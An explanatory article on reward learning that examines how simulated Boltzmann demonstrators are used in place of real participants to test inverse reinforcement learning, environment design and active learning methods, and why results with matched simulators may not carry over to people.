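# Simulated Boltzmann demonstrators versus real participants in reward-learning experiments

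## What is a simulated Boltzmann demonstrator, and why do researchers use one?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from the person's behaviour. The evidence may be demonstrations, choices between two options, ratings, or something less deliberate, such as reaching for a robot's off switch. The result is a reward function, which represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each state or action. A robot can then plan to collect as much reward as possible. Reward learning from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, from a reward to behaviour.

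Reward-learning methods are hard to test on people because the experimenter can't directly observe a person's true reward function. Researchers often use a simulated demonstrator instead, a program that stands in for the person and acts on a reward function the experimenter has written. Many of these programs follow the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. The choice of demonstrator matters a good deal for methods that decide what to ask, because they depend on a forecast of how the person will respond. Active learning methods pick the next question based on how informative the answer is expected to be. Environment design methods pick or alter the surroundings in which the person demonstrates. Maximin environment design, for instance, does so by a worst-case rule.

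### A rug, a goal and a formula

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) illustrate reward learning with a small grid. A robot has to get from a start square to a goal square with a rug in the way. The reward has separate weights for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If a person who never errs demonstrates a path that goes around the rug and ends at the goal, that single path rules out every reward that favors walking on the rug, getting it dirty or avoiding the goal. A comparison gives the robot less information. If the person is shown two paths that both reach the goal, one across the rug and one around it, and picks the detour, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the goal.

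People do err, though. Someone who hates footprints on the rug may still clip a corner of it, and under the never-errs reading that one slip eliminates the true reward for good. The Boltzmann model makes room for slips:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(β·Q(s,a))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards, so the Q of stepping onto the rug includes the rug, the dirt and any later reward from the goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each action's exponential is divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions, so that the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient, β, controls how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. It acts at random when β is zero, and its probability of taking a best action approaches one as β goes to infinity.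 One variant, used in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), replaces Q with a "soft" Q, which takes into account that later choices will be noisy too.

For a choice between two whole paths, or trajectories, A and B, the matching formula is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

where r is the total reward along the trajectory. Statisticians know this as the Bradley-Terry model. Say the detour is worth exactly 1 more than the walk across the rug. At β = 0.1 the demonstrator picks the detour 52% of the time, which is barely better than a coin. At β = 1 it is 73%, and at β = 5 it is 99.3%.

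The formula depends only on the product of β and the difference in value. A β of 5 with a difference of 1 gives the same behaviour as a β of 1 with a difference of 5, so "β = 1" means little without the scale of the rewards. This is easy to forget because, as Ghosal and colleagues point out, many papers leave β out altogether, which amounts to setting it to 1.

The same coefficient, β, determines how much a learner should conclude from what it observes. Suppose the learner initially considers it equally likely that the person minds the rug, which makes the detour worth 1 more, or doesn't, which makes the shorter walk across worth 1 more. If the person takes the detour, Bayes' rule puts the probability that they mind the rug at 52%, 73% or 99.3%, depending on which of the three values of β the learner assumes. A learner that assumes too high a β will be nearly certain after seeing one path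 that may have been an accident.

### Where the model came from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the relative odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on the other options available. If choice probabilities obey this axiom and are never zero, they must be proportional to a fixed weight for each option. The Boltzmann model sets that weight to the exponential of the option's value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives the same formula another way. A person perceives each option's value with random error and picks the option that looks best. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the resulting choice probabilities exactly match the Boltzmann model.

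The formula entered IRL in two versions. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied it to single actions, as in the formula for π above, and used Bayes' rule to turn observed actions into a probability distribution over rewards. They justified the exponential by saying that it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with". In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied the formula to whole paths in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

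Two Boltzmann demonstrators with the same reward and β can behave differently, depending on whether the exponential applies to paths or to actions. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes from A to B, where the first junction offers either route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. Each route gets a third of the traffic if the exponential applies to paths, but route 3 gets half and the others a quarter each if it applies to actions.

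Jeon and colleagues justify modeling a person's choices with a Boltzmann distribution by starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for good enough. Suppose all we know about a person is that, on average, their choices fall short of the best available reward by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice fit that description. Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the most spread-out distribution that fits, on the grounds that any other would add an assumption we have no evidence for. We find it by maximizing the entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), while holding the average reward at the best reward minus ε and the total probability at one. Setting the derivative to zero gives log p(c) = β·r(c) + constant, which is the Boltzmann model, where β is the multiplier that enforces the condition on average reward.

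Each ε corresponds to one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. In the rug example, a person who gives up an average of 0.27 of a point per choice has a β of 1, and one who gives up 0.007 has a β of 5. The argument gives the distribution to assume when we know only the average shortfall. If we also knew that people keep clipping the same corner, that would add a constraint, and the maximum-entropy distribution would generally be different.

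### The validation loop

To test a learning method with a simulated demonstrator, the experimenter writes down a true reward for the grid, computes Q, and samples actions from the formula to produce one path or a few dozen. The learning method receives the paths but not the true reward, and returns its own estimate of that reward. The experimenter then runs a planner on the estimate and adds up what the resulting route earns under the true reward. If the best possible route earns 8 and this one earns 6, the regret is 2, which is the value lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one.

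Researchers measure regret rather than comparing the learned weights with the true ones because many different rewards produce the same behaviour. Doubling every weight leaves the optimal routes unchanged, and, as Ziebart and colleagues note, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Regret ignores differences that have no practical effect. It is most informative in environments the learner hasn't seen, since a learner that confuses the rug with, say, the middle of the room may still do perfectly well on the original grid.

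*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) is a clear example of a study with a matched simulator, meaning a simulated demonstrator that follows the same behaviour model the learning method assumes. Its simulated answers came from the same likelihood formula that the learner used to interpret them. The method chose 20 questions in one training environment and was scored by its regret across a set of unseen test environments. Exact inference was possible because the set of possible rewards was finite, with a million in most runs.

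In active methods, the learner also decides what happens next. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner sets a parameter of the environment before each demonstration (in the experiments, the starting state) to gain the most information about the reward. The learner uses the Boltzmann formula both to infer the reward and to predict which starting state will produce an informative path. If the simulator is matched, the path comes from the same distribution the learner used for its prediction.

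The score varies from paper to paper. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports the reward obtained as a percentage of the maximum possible. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, reports a normalized return, which is the trained agent's average return divided by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. Computing either score requires a true reward.

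### Four different stand-ins

Authors use "synthetic", "simulated" and "oracle" loosely, and at least four kinds of program go by those names.

The simplest simulated demonstrator is the scripted teacher, which compares the true rewards of two clips of behaviour and always picks the clip with the higher reward. It is equivalent to a Boltzmann demonstrator with infinite β. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used synthetic answers of this kind alongside answers from real people, and *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) described labels from a known reward as the standard approach.

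A Boltzmann simulator has the same access to the true reward but samples its answer, so it sometimes prefers the worse clip, mostly when the two have similar rewards. The true reward can be a large model instead of a handful of weights. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback to score two language model responses, then turns the scores into a simulated choice with the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers hope that choices from a model much larger than the ones in training will be complicated enough for the results to carry over to people.

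Other researchers train a policy by reinforcement learning on the true reward and use it in place of the human. Any mistakes it makes come from incomplete training, and no formula describes them in advance. Ramachandran and Amir did something similar in the paper that brought the Boltzmann formula into Bayesian IRL, where neither of their simulated experts was a Boltzmann demonstrator. One was a learning agent that they stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) also takes feedback from a trained policy, with separate settings for how often the feedback comes and how much of it is random. The paper calls this a "synthetic oracle" and cites the 2017 work on human preferences as precedent, although the oracle there was a scripted teacher.

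Other simulators have a built-in bias. Ghosal and colleagues programmed a short-sighted demonstrator, an optimist who overrates the chance of good outcomes, and one who attends only to the most intense moments. Each was Boltzmann-rational about its own distorted values, so no β makes it Boltzmann-rational about the true ones. B-Pref includes a teacher that gives more weight to the end of a clip and another that flips one answer in ten. These are more lifelike than a scripted teacher, but it is hard to say by how much. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that B-Pref's errors are based neither on the research on cognitive biases nor on human data.

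The choice of simulated teacher can decide a study's result. Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms with all of their simulated teachers. Both algorithms did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did poorly with the teacher that flips answers and with the Boltzmann teacher at β = 1. The poor results with the Boltzmann teacher are surprising because both algorithms fit their reward with the Bradley-Terry formula, which nominally assumes that kind of teacher. Even a simulator that matches an algorithm's assumptions can be a hard test if it is noisy enough, and "works with simulated feedback" may mean only that a method works with a teacher that never makes mistakes.

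### The case for simulating

The best reason to simulate demonstrators is that researchers know their true reward. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) starts with simulated demonstrators for this reason, since researchers have no access to the true reward of any particular human. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, had over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers but could not compute regret on any of it. They instead scored their method on how well it predicted withheld routes. Its most likely path matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the action-level model. The method predicted routes better, but this result leaves open how close either model's reward came to what the drivers cared about.

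Authors most readily cite the cost of human participants, and its effect is visible in the 2017 study. On the simulated robot tasks, each curve for synthetic feedback averages five runs, while each curve for human feedback is a single run. On two of those tasks, one of the authors gave the feedback because time was short. The TAMER paper also makes a fair point that evaluations with only a few humans can lead to false conclusions by chance alone. With a simulator, researchers can repeat the same questions ten times with different random seeds, and another laboratory can reproduce the experiment exactly.

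Researchers can also set a simulated demonstrator's β, which they can't do with a volunteer. Ghosal and colleagues could give one simulated person a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for pressing a stop button, then test what happened when the learner assumed 1 throughout. By varying β, they found that comparisons carry more information than demonstrations when the person is very noisy, and less when the person is reliable. This pattern would be very hard to detect in a study with a few dozen participants.

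Researchers also use Boltzmann demonstrators for mathematical reasons. Lindner and El-Assady think the main reason for simple human models is that they keep learning tractable, and theoretical work supports this. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if a learned policy still has a significant chance of high regret, there is some state in which observing one more expert action would provide at least a stated amount of information. The proof needs a formula for the expert's actions and uses the Boltzmann model. A simulator that matches this model is the right way to check such a result, because if a method fails when all its assumptions hold, testing it with human participants would not fix the problem.

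Testing algorithms only on synthetic demonstrations is "very common", according to Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), who warn that it may favour algorithms that do badly with human demonstrations. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, they trained more than 500,000 agents to imitate both synthetic and human demonstrations.

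## Who gave the demonstrations in published tests of environment design and active learning?

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) propose learning a reward by changing the environment in which a person demonstrates. In their experiments, programs rather than people gave all the demonstrations. The paper compares deliberately chosen environments with random ones, and a 2026 paper on the same problem uses its method as a baseline.

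### A maze that exposes a bad guess

The running example is a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. The learner doesn't know where the goals or the lava are, and it can only add, remove or shift obstacles. If it keeps putting the demonstrator in the same maze, the demonstrator will keep walking to the nearest goal, and the learner will never find out where the other two are.

Kleine Buening and colleagues have the learner pick the maze where its current guess would do worst. The guess is a set of candidate rewards, each with a probability. Under a candidate reward R in an environment T, a policy π loses the difference between the best value any policy could expect, V*(R,T), and the value that π itself can expect, V^π(R,T). The average of that loss over the candidates is the Bayesian regret:

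BR(T, π) = E[V*(R,T) − V^π(R,T)]

The learner then picks the environment that solves

max over T of min over π of BR(T, π)

The inner minimization finds the policy with the lowest average loss across the candidate rewards. Because value is linear in reward, this is the policy that is optimal for the average of those rewards, so ordinary planning can find it. The outer maximization selects the environment where this minimum loss is largest.

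Suppose the learner has already identified goal A and assigns equal probability to a second goal being at B or at C. Each goal is worth one point, and there is time to reach only one square. In a maze where A is easy to reach, going to A loses nothing wherever the second goal is, so the Bayesian regret is zero. In a maze where obstacles wall off A, the learner has to guess between B and C, and its expected loss is half a point. The learner picks the maze with A walled off, and the demonstrator's path through it shows whether the second goal is at B or C.

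If the obstacles walled off all three squares, no policy could score anything and the regret would fall back to zero, so the rule tends to avoid unsolvable mazes. It also uses no demonstrations on squares that no good path would cross. If the maximin regret reaches zero, the average of the candidate rewards is good enough to plan with in every available environment.

The full procedure, ED-BIRL, combines this rule with Bayesian IRL. The learner draws a sample of rewards from its current beliefs and searches for the maximin maze, going square by square through the possible obstacles until the values settle. The demonstrator walks through that maze, and the learner updates its beliefs:

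P(R | paths) ∝ P(R) · ∏ π(a|s; R,T)

The product includes every action in every path so far, and π is the Boltzmann formula, computed for the maze where the demonstrator took that action. Then the next round begins.

The learner uses the Boltzmann model only in the update. Unlike the rule in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the maximin rule doesn't use the model to predict the demonstrator's path. It is based on the assumption that a demonstration will be useful wherever the learner's best guess is poor.

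### Six walks through three mazes

In the maze experiment, goal squares gave a reward of 1, lava squares gave a reward of −1, and a discount factor of 0.9 made shorter paths better. The learner chose three mazes in turn and saw two paths through each. After those six paths, ED-BIRL had located all three goals and most of the lava.

Two other learners used the same Bayesian inference but didn't choose their mazes. One saw the same maze every time, and the other saw random mazes in which each square had a 30% chance of holding an obstacle. Neither found all three goals. Some of the random mazes cut the demonstrator off from every goal, but the learner given random mazes still missed goals when the experimenters ruled such mazes out and allowed eight rounds instead of three.

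The evidence from the mazes is a handful of pictured runs on two layouts. Another test gives averages over five randomly generated problems with 50 states and 4 actions. In that test, the rewards ED-BIRL learned worked better in 500 unseen environments than those learned from randomly chosen environments or from a fixed one.

### When random choice does as well

ED-BIRL is too slow for large problems, so Kleine Buening and colleagues built a second version, ED-AIRL, on the existing method adversarial IRL. Adversarial IRL returns one reward estimate instead of a distribution, so ED-AIRL estimates a separate reward from each environment seen so far and treats those estimates as equally likely candidates. It also fits one reward to all the demonstrations together, as its best guess. It then chooses the next environment to be the one where a policy trained on the best guess falls furthest short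 when scored by the separate estimates.

The ED-AIRL experiments used a continuous maze, where the agent collects targets, and four simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine. Each task had 20 environments available for demonstrations and 10 others for testing, with different walls for the maze and different gravity or body measurements for the robots. ED-AIRL chose 10 of the 20 for the maze and 5 for each robot. A second learner chose the same number at random, and a third learned only from the unaltered task. Each learner received 50 demonstrations in total.

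The scores are normalized returns on the test environments, with standard errors. A score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random, and 100 matches the demonstrator.

| Task | Designed choice | Random choice | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
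| Ant | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 |

Designed choice did better on the continuous maze and Swimmer and slightly worse on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The averages cover only five runs for the maze and ten for each robot, and no gap between designed and random choice is much more than one and a half times its standard error. On Ant, all three learners did worse than acting at random, as expected, since adversarial IRL was already known to fail there.

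On some tasks, seeing several environments seems to matter more than choosing them well. On Hopper, both learners that saw five environments scored above 50, while the learner that saw one scored 34. In the continuous maze, the demonstrator collected the targets in the order right, middle, left, and the reward learned from that single environment favored the same order. When the right-hand target was blocked off, this reward penalized the agent for collecting the other two.

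Part of ED-AIRL's advantage on the continuous maze may come from how the experimenters built the set of 20 environments. They disabled the agent in one of them, so a demonstration there carries no information. ED-AIRL consistently avoided that environment, while a learner choosing at random would pick it in nearly half its runs. Real collections of environments may well include some useless ones, but the size of the gain will depend on how many.

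It is also uncertain whether learning a reward is the right approach. On Swimmer, behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward, scored 130 on the test environments, while ED-AIRL scored 69.

### The "human expert"

According to the appendix, the expert in the discrete maze was a Boltzmann-rational policy that broke ties between the best actions at random, although the paper's main text repeatedly calls the demonstrator a "human expert". ED-BIRL interprets paths with the same formula, so the simulator matched the learner's model of the demonstrator.

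The experts in the continuous tasks were policies trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The experimenters trained one per environment, with the same settings and number of steps, so a score of 100 on these tasks means matching a PPO policy. These experts are a somewhat harder test than the Boltzmann expert because their mistakes don't follow the formula the learner assumes, but they were still trained only to maximize the programmed reward.

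The discrete maze would have been easy to try on volunteers, since six short walks through a grid take a few minutes. But a person probably could not steer the joints of a simulated HalfCheetah by hand, one small time step after another. ED-AIRL also took between half a day and a full day of computing to run five rounds on a robot task, so a live demonstrator would have had to wait hours between environments.

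### Learning from a maze with no way out

Two of the three authors returned to the problem in November 2026 with *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), which gives the learner a fixed list of environments and lets it choose where to see the next demonstration. The learner first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment that would provide the most information about whatever is still uncertain and affects performance elsewhere on the list. Unlike the 2024 paper, this one proves how fast the learner's loss shrinks as demonstrations accumulate.

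The expert is again a program, a "soft" Boltzmann demonstrator that accounts for its own later randomness. The learner is given the demonstrator's exact level of randomness.

In one experiment on sets of 100 small mazes, a version of the new method that skipped the initial cycling needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that plain cycling reached with 100. In another, the learners saw 100 demonstrations in randomly generated environments, and the experimenters measured their worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. When the training environments differed unevenly, the loss was 0.136 for the new method (0.126 without the initial cycling), 0.165 for the 2024 method and 0.196 for plain cycling. When they differed evenly, the choice of environment hardly mattered, with losses of 0.029 for the new method, 0.033 for the 2024 method and 0.032 for plain cycling.

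Surprisingly, the new method often picked mazes with no route to any goal, which made up about a third of each set. Villin and colleagues explain that such mazes can be informative, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that they yield no information. A soft Boltzmann expert with nothing to gain moves uniformly at random, so the learner infers that every square the expert can reach is worth the same.

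This works because the program wanders, whereas a volunteer who realized there was no way out might stop moving. The reward in these mazes comes from waiting on a goal square, so to the learner that volunteer would look like someone who had found a goal. The most informative environment with a simulated demonstrator could therefore be one of the most misleading with a human one, although nobody has compared the two on these mazes.

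Villin and colleagues consider imperfect people only in theory, by analyzing a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task, or more or less random than the learner assumes. The learner's loss then has an extra term that more demonstrations can't remove, equal at most to a constant times the demonstrator's own shortfall. If the person's randomness is the only mismatch, the bound on the shortfall grows with the square of the relative error in the assumed randomness coefficient. An error of 10% contributes a factor of 0.01, and an error of 50% a factor of 0.25.

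That is reassuring for small errors, but the result holds only if a single reward, close to the true one, explains what the person does in every environment. It wouldn't cover someone who behaves sensibly in most mazes but gives up in the impossible ones.

### Experts in other papers

Active IRL began with Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), who illustrated their method on simulated examples. Their learner queries the expert in the state where the expert's action is most uncertain. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Brown, Cui and Niekum chose queries by risk instead. Their learner queries the starting state from which its policy might do much worse than the expert's, measured by a high percentile of the regret.

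*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) retests both rules alongside its own new ones on gridworlds. Every rule queried the same simulated Boltzmann demonstrator, with a β of 4 in one set of grids and 2 in another, and the learner was given the value. The risk rule did about as well as the new ones when the agent could start from any square. When there were only two possible starting squares, a new rule that gave more weight to the states its policy would visit did much better, reaching zero regret by the fiftieth query.

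The same paper gives an example of a method that doesn't need testing on volunteers, because it fails even with a simulated demonstrator that behaves as the method assumes. Under this method, which Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed in 2023, the learner requests a path from wherever the expert's actions are hardest to predict. The test grid had a "jail" square that the agent could never leave. Every action in jail is equally useless, so a Boltzmann demonstrator picks among them at random, and its actions stay unpredictable however often the learner watches. The learner therefore requested demonstrations from jail every time and learned nothing useful. With either of the paper's own methods, it found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

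The demonstrations in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* came from a Boltzmann program with a β of 1, and the experimenters drew the true rewards from the learner's prior. The learner learned more from one whole path than from one action, but it learned even more from as many single actions as a path contains if it could choose the state for each. Which to request therefore depends on how much effort each takes a person, which can't be measured with a simulated demonstrator.

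Some papers assume idealized experts. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh show that a learner free to set any task can identify the expert's reward if it sees the expert's complete policy for each task. In Lindner, Krause and Ramponi's *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner explores by itself and the expert labels the path with actions. Its theory, like all earlier theory on how many demonstrations IRL needs, assumes an expert who never errs, so seeing the expert act once in each state is enough to know the best policy.

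He and Dragan's *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has no demonstrator. A person drafts a reward function, the learner searches for an unusual environment where the draft would fail, and the person revises it. This is also environment design, but the relevant human errors are mistakes in writing the reward function rather than in demonstrating a task.

Human participants are much more common in active learning from preferences, where people compare clips of behaviour. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) lists 45 studies of preference learning. Six have "active" in their titles, and five of these tested with people other than their own authors, in groups of 10 to 70.

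| Evidence | Work | What the expert provides | Who or what the expert is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Amin, Jiang and Singh | A complete policy for each task | An idealized expert |
| Theory | Lindner, Krause and Ramponi | Actions along the learner's path | An expert who never errs |
| Simulation | Lopes and colleagues | Single actions | A simulated expert |
| Simulation | Brown, Cui and Niekum's rule, as rerun in 2025 | Single actions | A Boltzmann program, β of 2 or 4 |
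| Simulation | Kleine Buening and colleagues, discrete maze | Whole paths | A Boltzmann program |
| Simulation | Kleine Buening and colleagues, continuous tasks | Whole paths | Policies trained with PPO |
| Simulation | *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Whole paths or single actions | A Boltzmann program, β of 1 |
| Simulation | *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Whole paths or single actions | A Boltzmann program, β of 2 or 4 |
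| Simulation | Villin and colleagues | Whole paths | A "soft" Boltzmann program |
| People | Five active preference studies listed by Muslimani and Taylor | Choices between clips | 10 to 70 participants per study |

The methods in the table with no human data are the ones that demand the most from the demonstrator. This split may be partly practical, since a person can compare two short clips in a few seconds with no training, while a demonstration takes skill and a new environment takes time to get used to.

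### A survey of 45 studies

Muslimani and Taylor compiled their list because they suspected that few researchers test with people, and then ran their own study with 16 participants. The list covers work from 2012 to 2024 on learning from preferences, but not environment design. They found the studies by searching the web and following citations to two well-known papers. They left out purely theoretical work, papers that had appeared only as preprints, and anything on language models. The list is a reasonable but not random sample of preference learning for robots and games.

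Of the 45 studies, 22 tested their algorithms with participants who weren't authors. The true share could be exactly half, because one 2023 paper appears in the list twice, once with 40 participants and once with none. Four of the 22 don't report how many participants they had. The other 18 had between 4 and 143, with a median of 19.

Only nine of the 22 studies with participants (41%) included non-experts, or one in five of all the studies listed. None of the 22 reported enough about its participants' gender, ethnicity or education for a reader to judge whom the results might apply to.

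## Why can a method succeed with a simulated demonstrator and fail with a person?

In tests of environment design, most simulated demonstrators chose their actions by the same formula that the learner used to interpret them. Such a test is circular because the learner infers the reward from behaviour by assuming how people act on their rewards, and the simulator is built to act that way. If the learner recovers the reward, the experimenters know that it made the inference correctly and had enough data, but they don't know whether people behave as assumed.

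Suppose the experimenters draw the true reward from the learner's own prior, as in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and generate the demonstrations from the learner's own likelihood. Then, by Bayes' rule, in the runs where the learner assigns 99% probability to some reward, that reward is the true one 99% of the time, apart from chance and errors in the computation. This holds for any likelihood, however unrealistic. A learner that assumed people walk away from whatever they want would be just as well calibrated, as long as the simulated demonstrator behaved that way too.

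Other fields have names for testing a method on data generated by the same model the method assumes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe reward learning as an inverse problem, in which researchers infer a hidden cause from its effects. Reconstructing an image from a medical scan is another. Researchers who work on inverse problems call such a test an "inverse crime" because the results tend to look too good. Cognitive scientists run much the same test on purpose and call it parameter recovery. They simulate a participant with known settings, fit their model to the simulated choices and check whether the fit recovers those settings. They still need real data to find out whether the model describes real participants.

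### A gap that people miss

An invented example shows how much a test with a matched simulator can miss. A learner must infer whether a person has reward A or reward B, and initially gives each a probability of one half. It designs a maze with a narrow gap in one wall. Going through the gap is worth 1 more than walking past it under reward A, and 1 less under reward B. The learner assumes a β of 5.

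The numbers match the rug example at the same β, so the learner assigns a 99.3% chance of walking past the gap to someone with reward B and a 0.7% chance to someone with reward A. If a person walks past, the learner assigns B a probability of 99.3%.

Now suppose the gap is hard to spot, and real people with reward A miss it 40% of the time. Walking past is then only weak evidence for B, and the correct probability of B is 0.993 / (0.993 + 0.4), or about 71%.

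The table shows how well three demonstrations work as a safeguard when the person has reward A and misses are independent.

| Times the person uses the gap | How often, with the simulator | How often, with people | Learner's probability of B | Correct probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.0% | 21.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 43.2% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 28.8% | 99.3% | 6% |
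| 0 | under 0.01% | 6.4% | over 99.99% | 94% |

When the demonstrator misses the gap at least twice, the learner assigns at least 99.3% probability to the wrong reward. This happens in 35% of trials with people and in roughly one of 7,500 with the simulator. The third row is the most alarming because the demonstrator did go through the gap once. Someone with reward B would hardly ever do that, so the single passage should outweigh the two misses and leave the learner 94% sure of A. Instead, the learner gives a miss and a passage equal weight and is nearly certain of B.

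When misses are independent, more demonstrations help, but slowly. The learner is still wrong 17% of the time after 21 demonstrations. It will eventually be right, because someone who uses the gap 60% of the time will eventually have used it in more than half of the demonstrations.

The problem is worse if 40% of people never see the gap, because repeating the demonstration then only adds to the learner's false confidence. Such a person walks past the gap every time, and the learner's odds in favor of B rise from 148 to 1 after one demonstration to 3.3 million to 1 after three. The correct probability of B stays at about 71%, since someone who has missed the gap once will keep missing it.

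A simulator could hide the problem even if it doesn't match the learner's formula. The PPO policies used as experts in the robot experiments had practised in each environment, and with enough practice in this maze they would probably have found the gap.

### Options the person never considered

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when the learner is wrong about a person's choice set, the options the person considers. In their example, a supermarket stocks two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging and fewer peanuts, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

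The learner's mistake comes from the sum in the Boltzmann formula, which covers every option in the choice set. If a person never saw the gap, their choice set contains only walking past. That choice has probability 1 under either reward, so the demonstration carries no information about which reward is correct. The learner includes the gap in the sum and therefore treats walking past as a rejection of it.

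Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in four gridworlds containing lava and a goal worth 2. A simulated person picked the best path on one list, and a robot interpreted the choice using a different list. They measured the harm as regret, which here means the loss compared with a robot that knew the person's real list, so it can be negative. Each row of the table averages 24 trials.

| The robot's list of paths | Is the best path on the person's list? | Mean regret |
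|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Has extra paths and lacks others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Has extra paths and lacks others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors in the list made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the bottom row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In one illustration, the person could choose only between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list lacked the other bad path and contained several shorter paths with less lava. The person's choice was therefore the worst on the robot's list, and the robot inferred that the person preferred long paths through lava.

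Someone who never sees the gap belongs in the fourth row, because the learner's list of paths is too long and the person's list lacks the best path. Errors of this type left the robot underconfident more often than overconfident, so the false certainty in the gap maze is not the typical result. However, the lists were random, which Freedman and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They also tested a more realistic bias in a fifth grid, where the person considered only paths that ended at the goal and overlooked one that avoided the lava altogether, and the regret there was 0.67.

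They suggest giving the robot a long list of options to be safe, since the worst failures happened when its list lacked some of the person's options. That is sensible advice for avoiding those failures, but it wouldn't help in the gap maze, where the learner goes wrong because its list includes an option the person doesn't know about.

### Why choosing the environment raises the stakes

Randomly chosen mazes might seldom contain a hidden gap that matters. A learner that maximizes expected information will search for mazes that do, because it favors environments where its model predicts that people with different rewards will behave very differently.

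Suppose the invented learner could also use an open maze with two routes in plain sight. One route is worth 0.4 more under reward A, and the other is worth 0.4 more under reward B. With β = 5, the learner expects people to take the less valuable route 12% of the time. Determining whether the reward is A or B would take one bit of information. The learner expects 0.94 bits from the gap maze and 0.47 from the open maze, so it chooses the gap maze.

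If people miss the gap 40% of the time and behave as assumed in the open maze, the gap maze is the wrong choice. Even an observer who knew about the misses would get only 0.37 bits from it. The learner's model leaves out these misses, so it does worse than if it had watched nobody, losing an average of 0.48 bits as measured by the change in the log probability it gives to the true reward. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a similar measure of the information gained or lost, relative to a true model, when an experiment is chosen using a wrong model.

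*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fragility of expected information gain to its using the model twice, first to predict what the learner will observe and then to work out what the learner would conclude from each observation. If the model is wrong, the learner can choose experiments that look highly informative but turn out not to be.

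Villin and colleagues' 2026 method has the same preference built in. It measures how informative an environment is by how sensitive the expert's best policy there is to small changes in the reward. When the available environments differed unevenly, it concentrated on the ones that had most in common with the rest, plus the single most isolated one. That is a good strategy with a simulated expert, but a person is likely to have the least practice in an unusual environment. If no other environment reveals the same part of the reward, nothing will correct a mistake made there.

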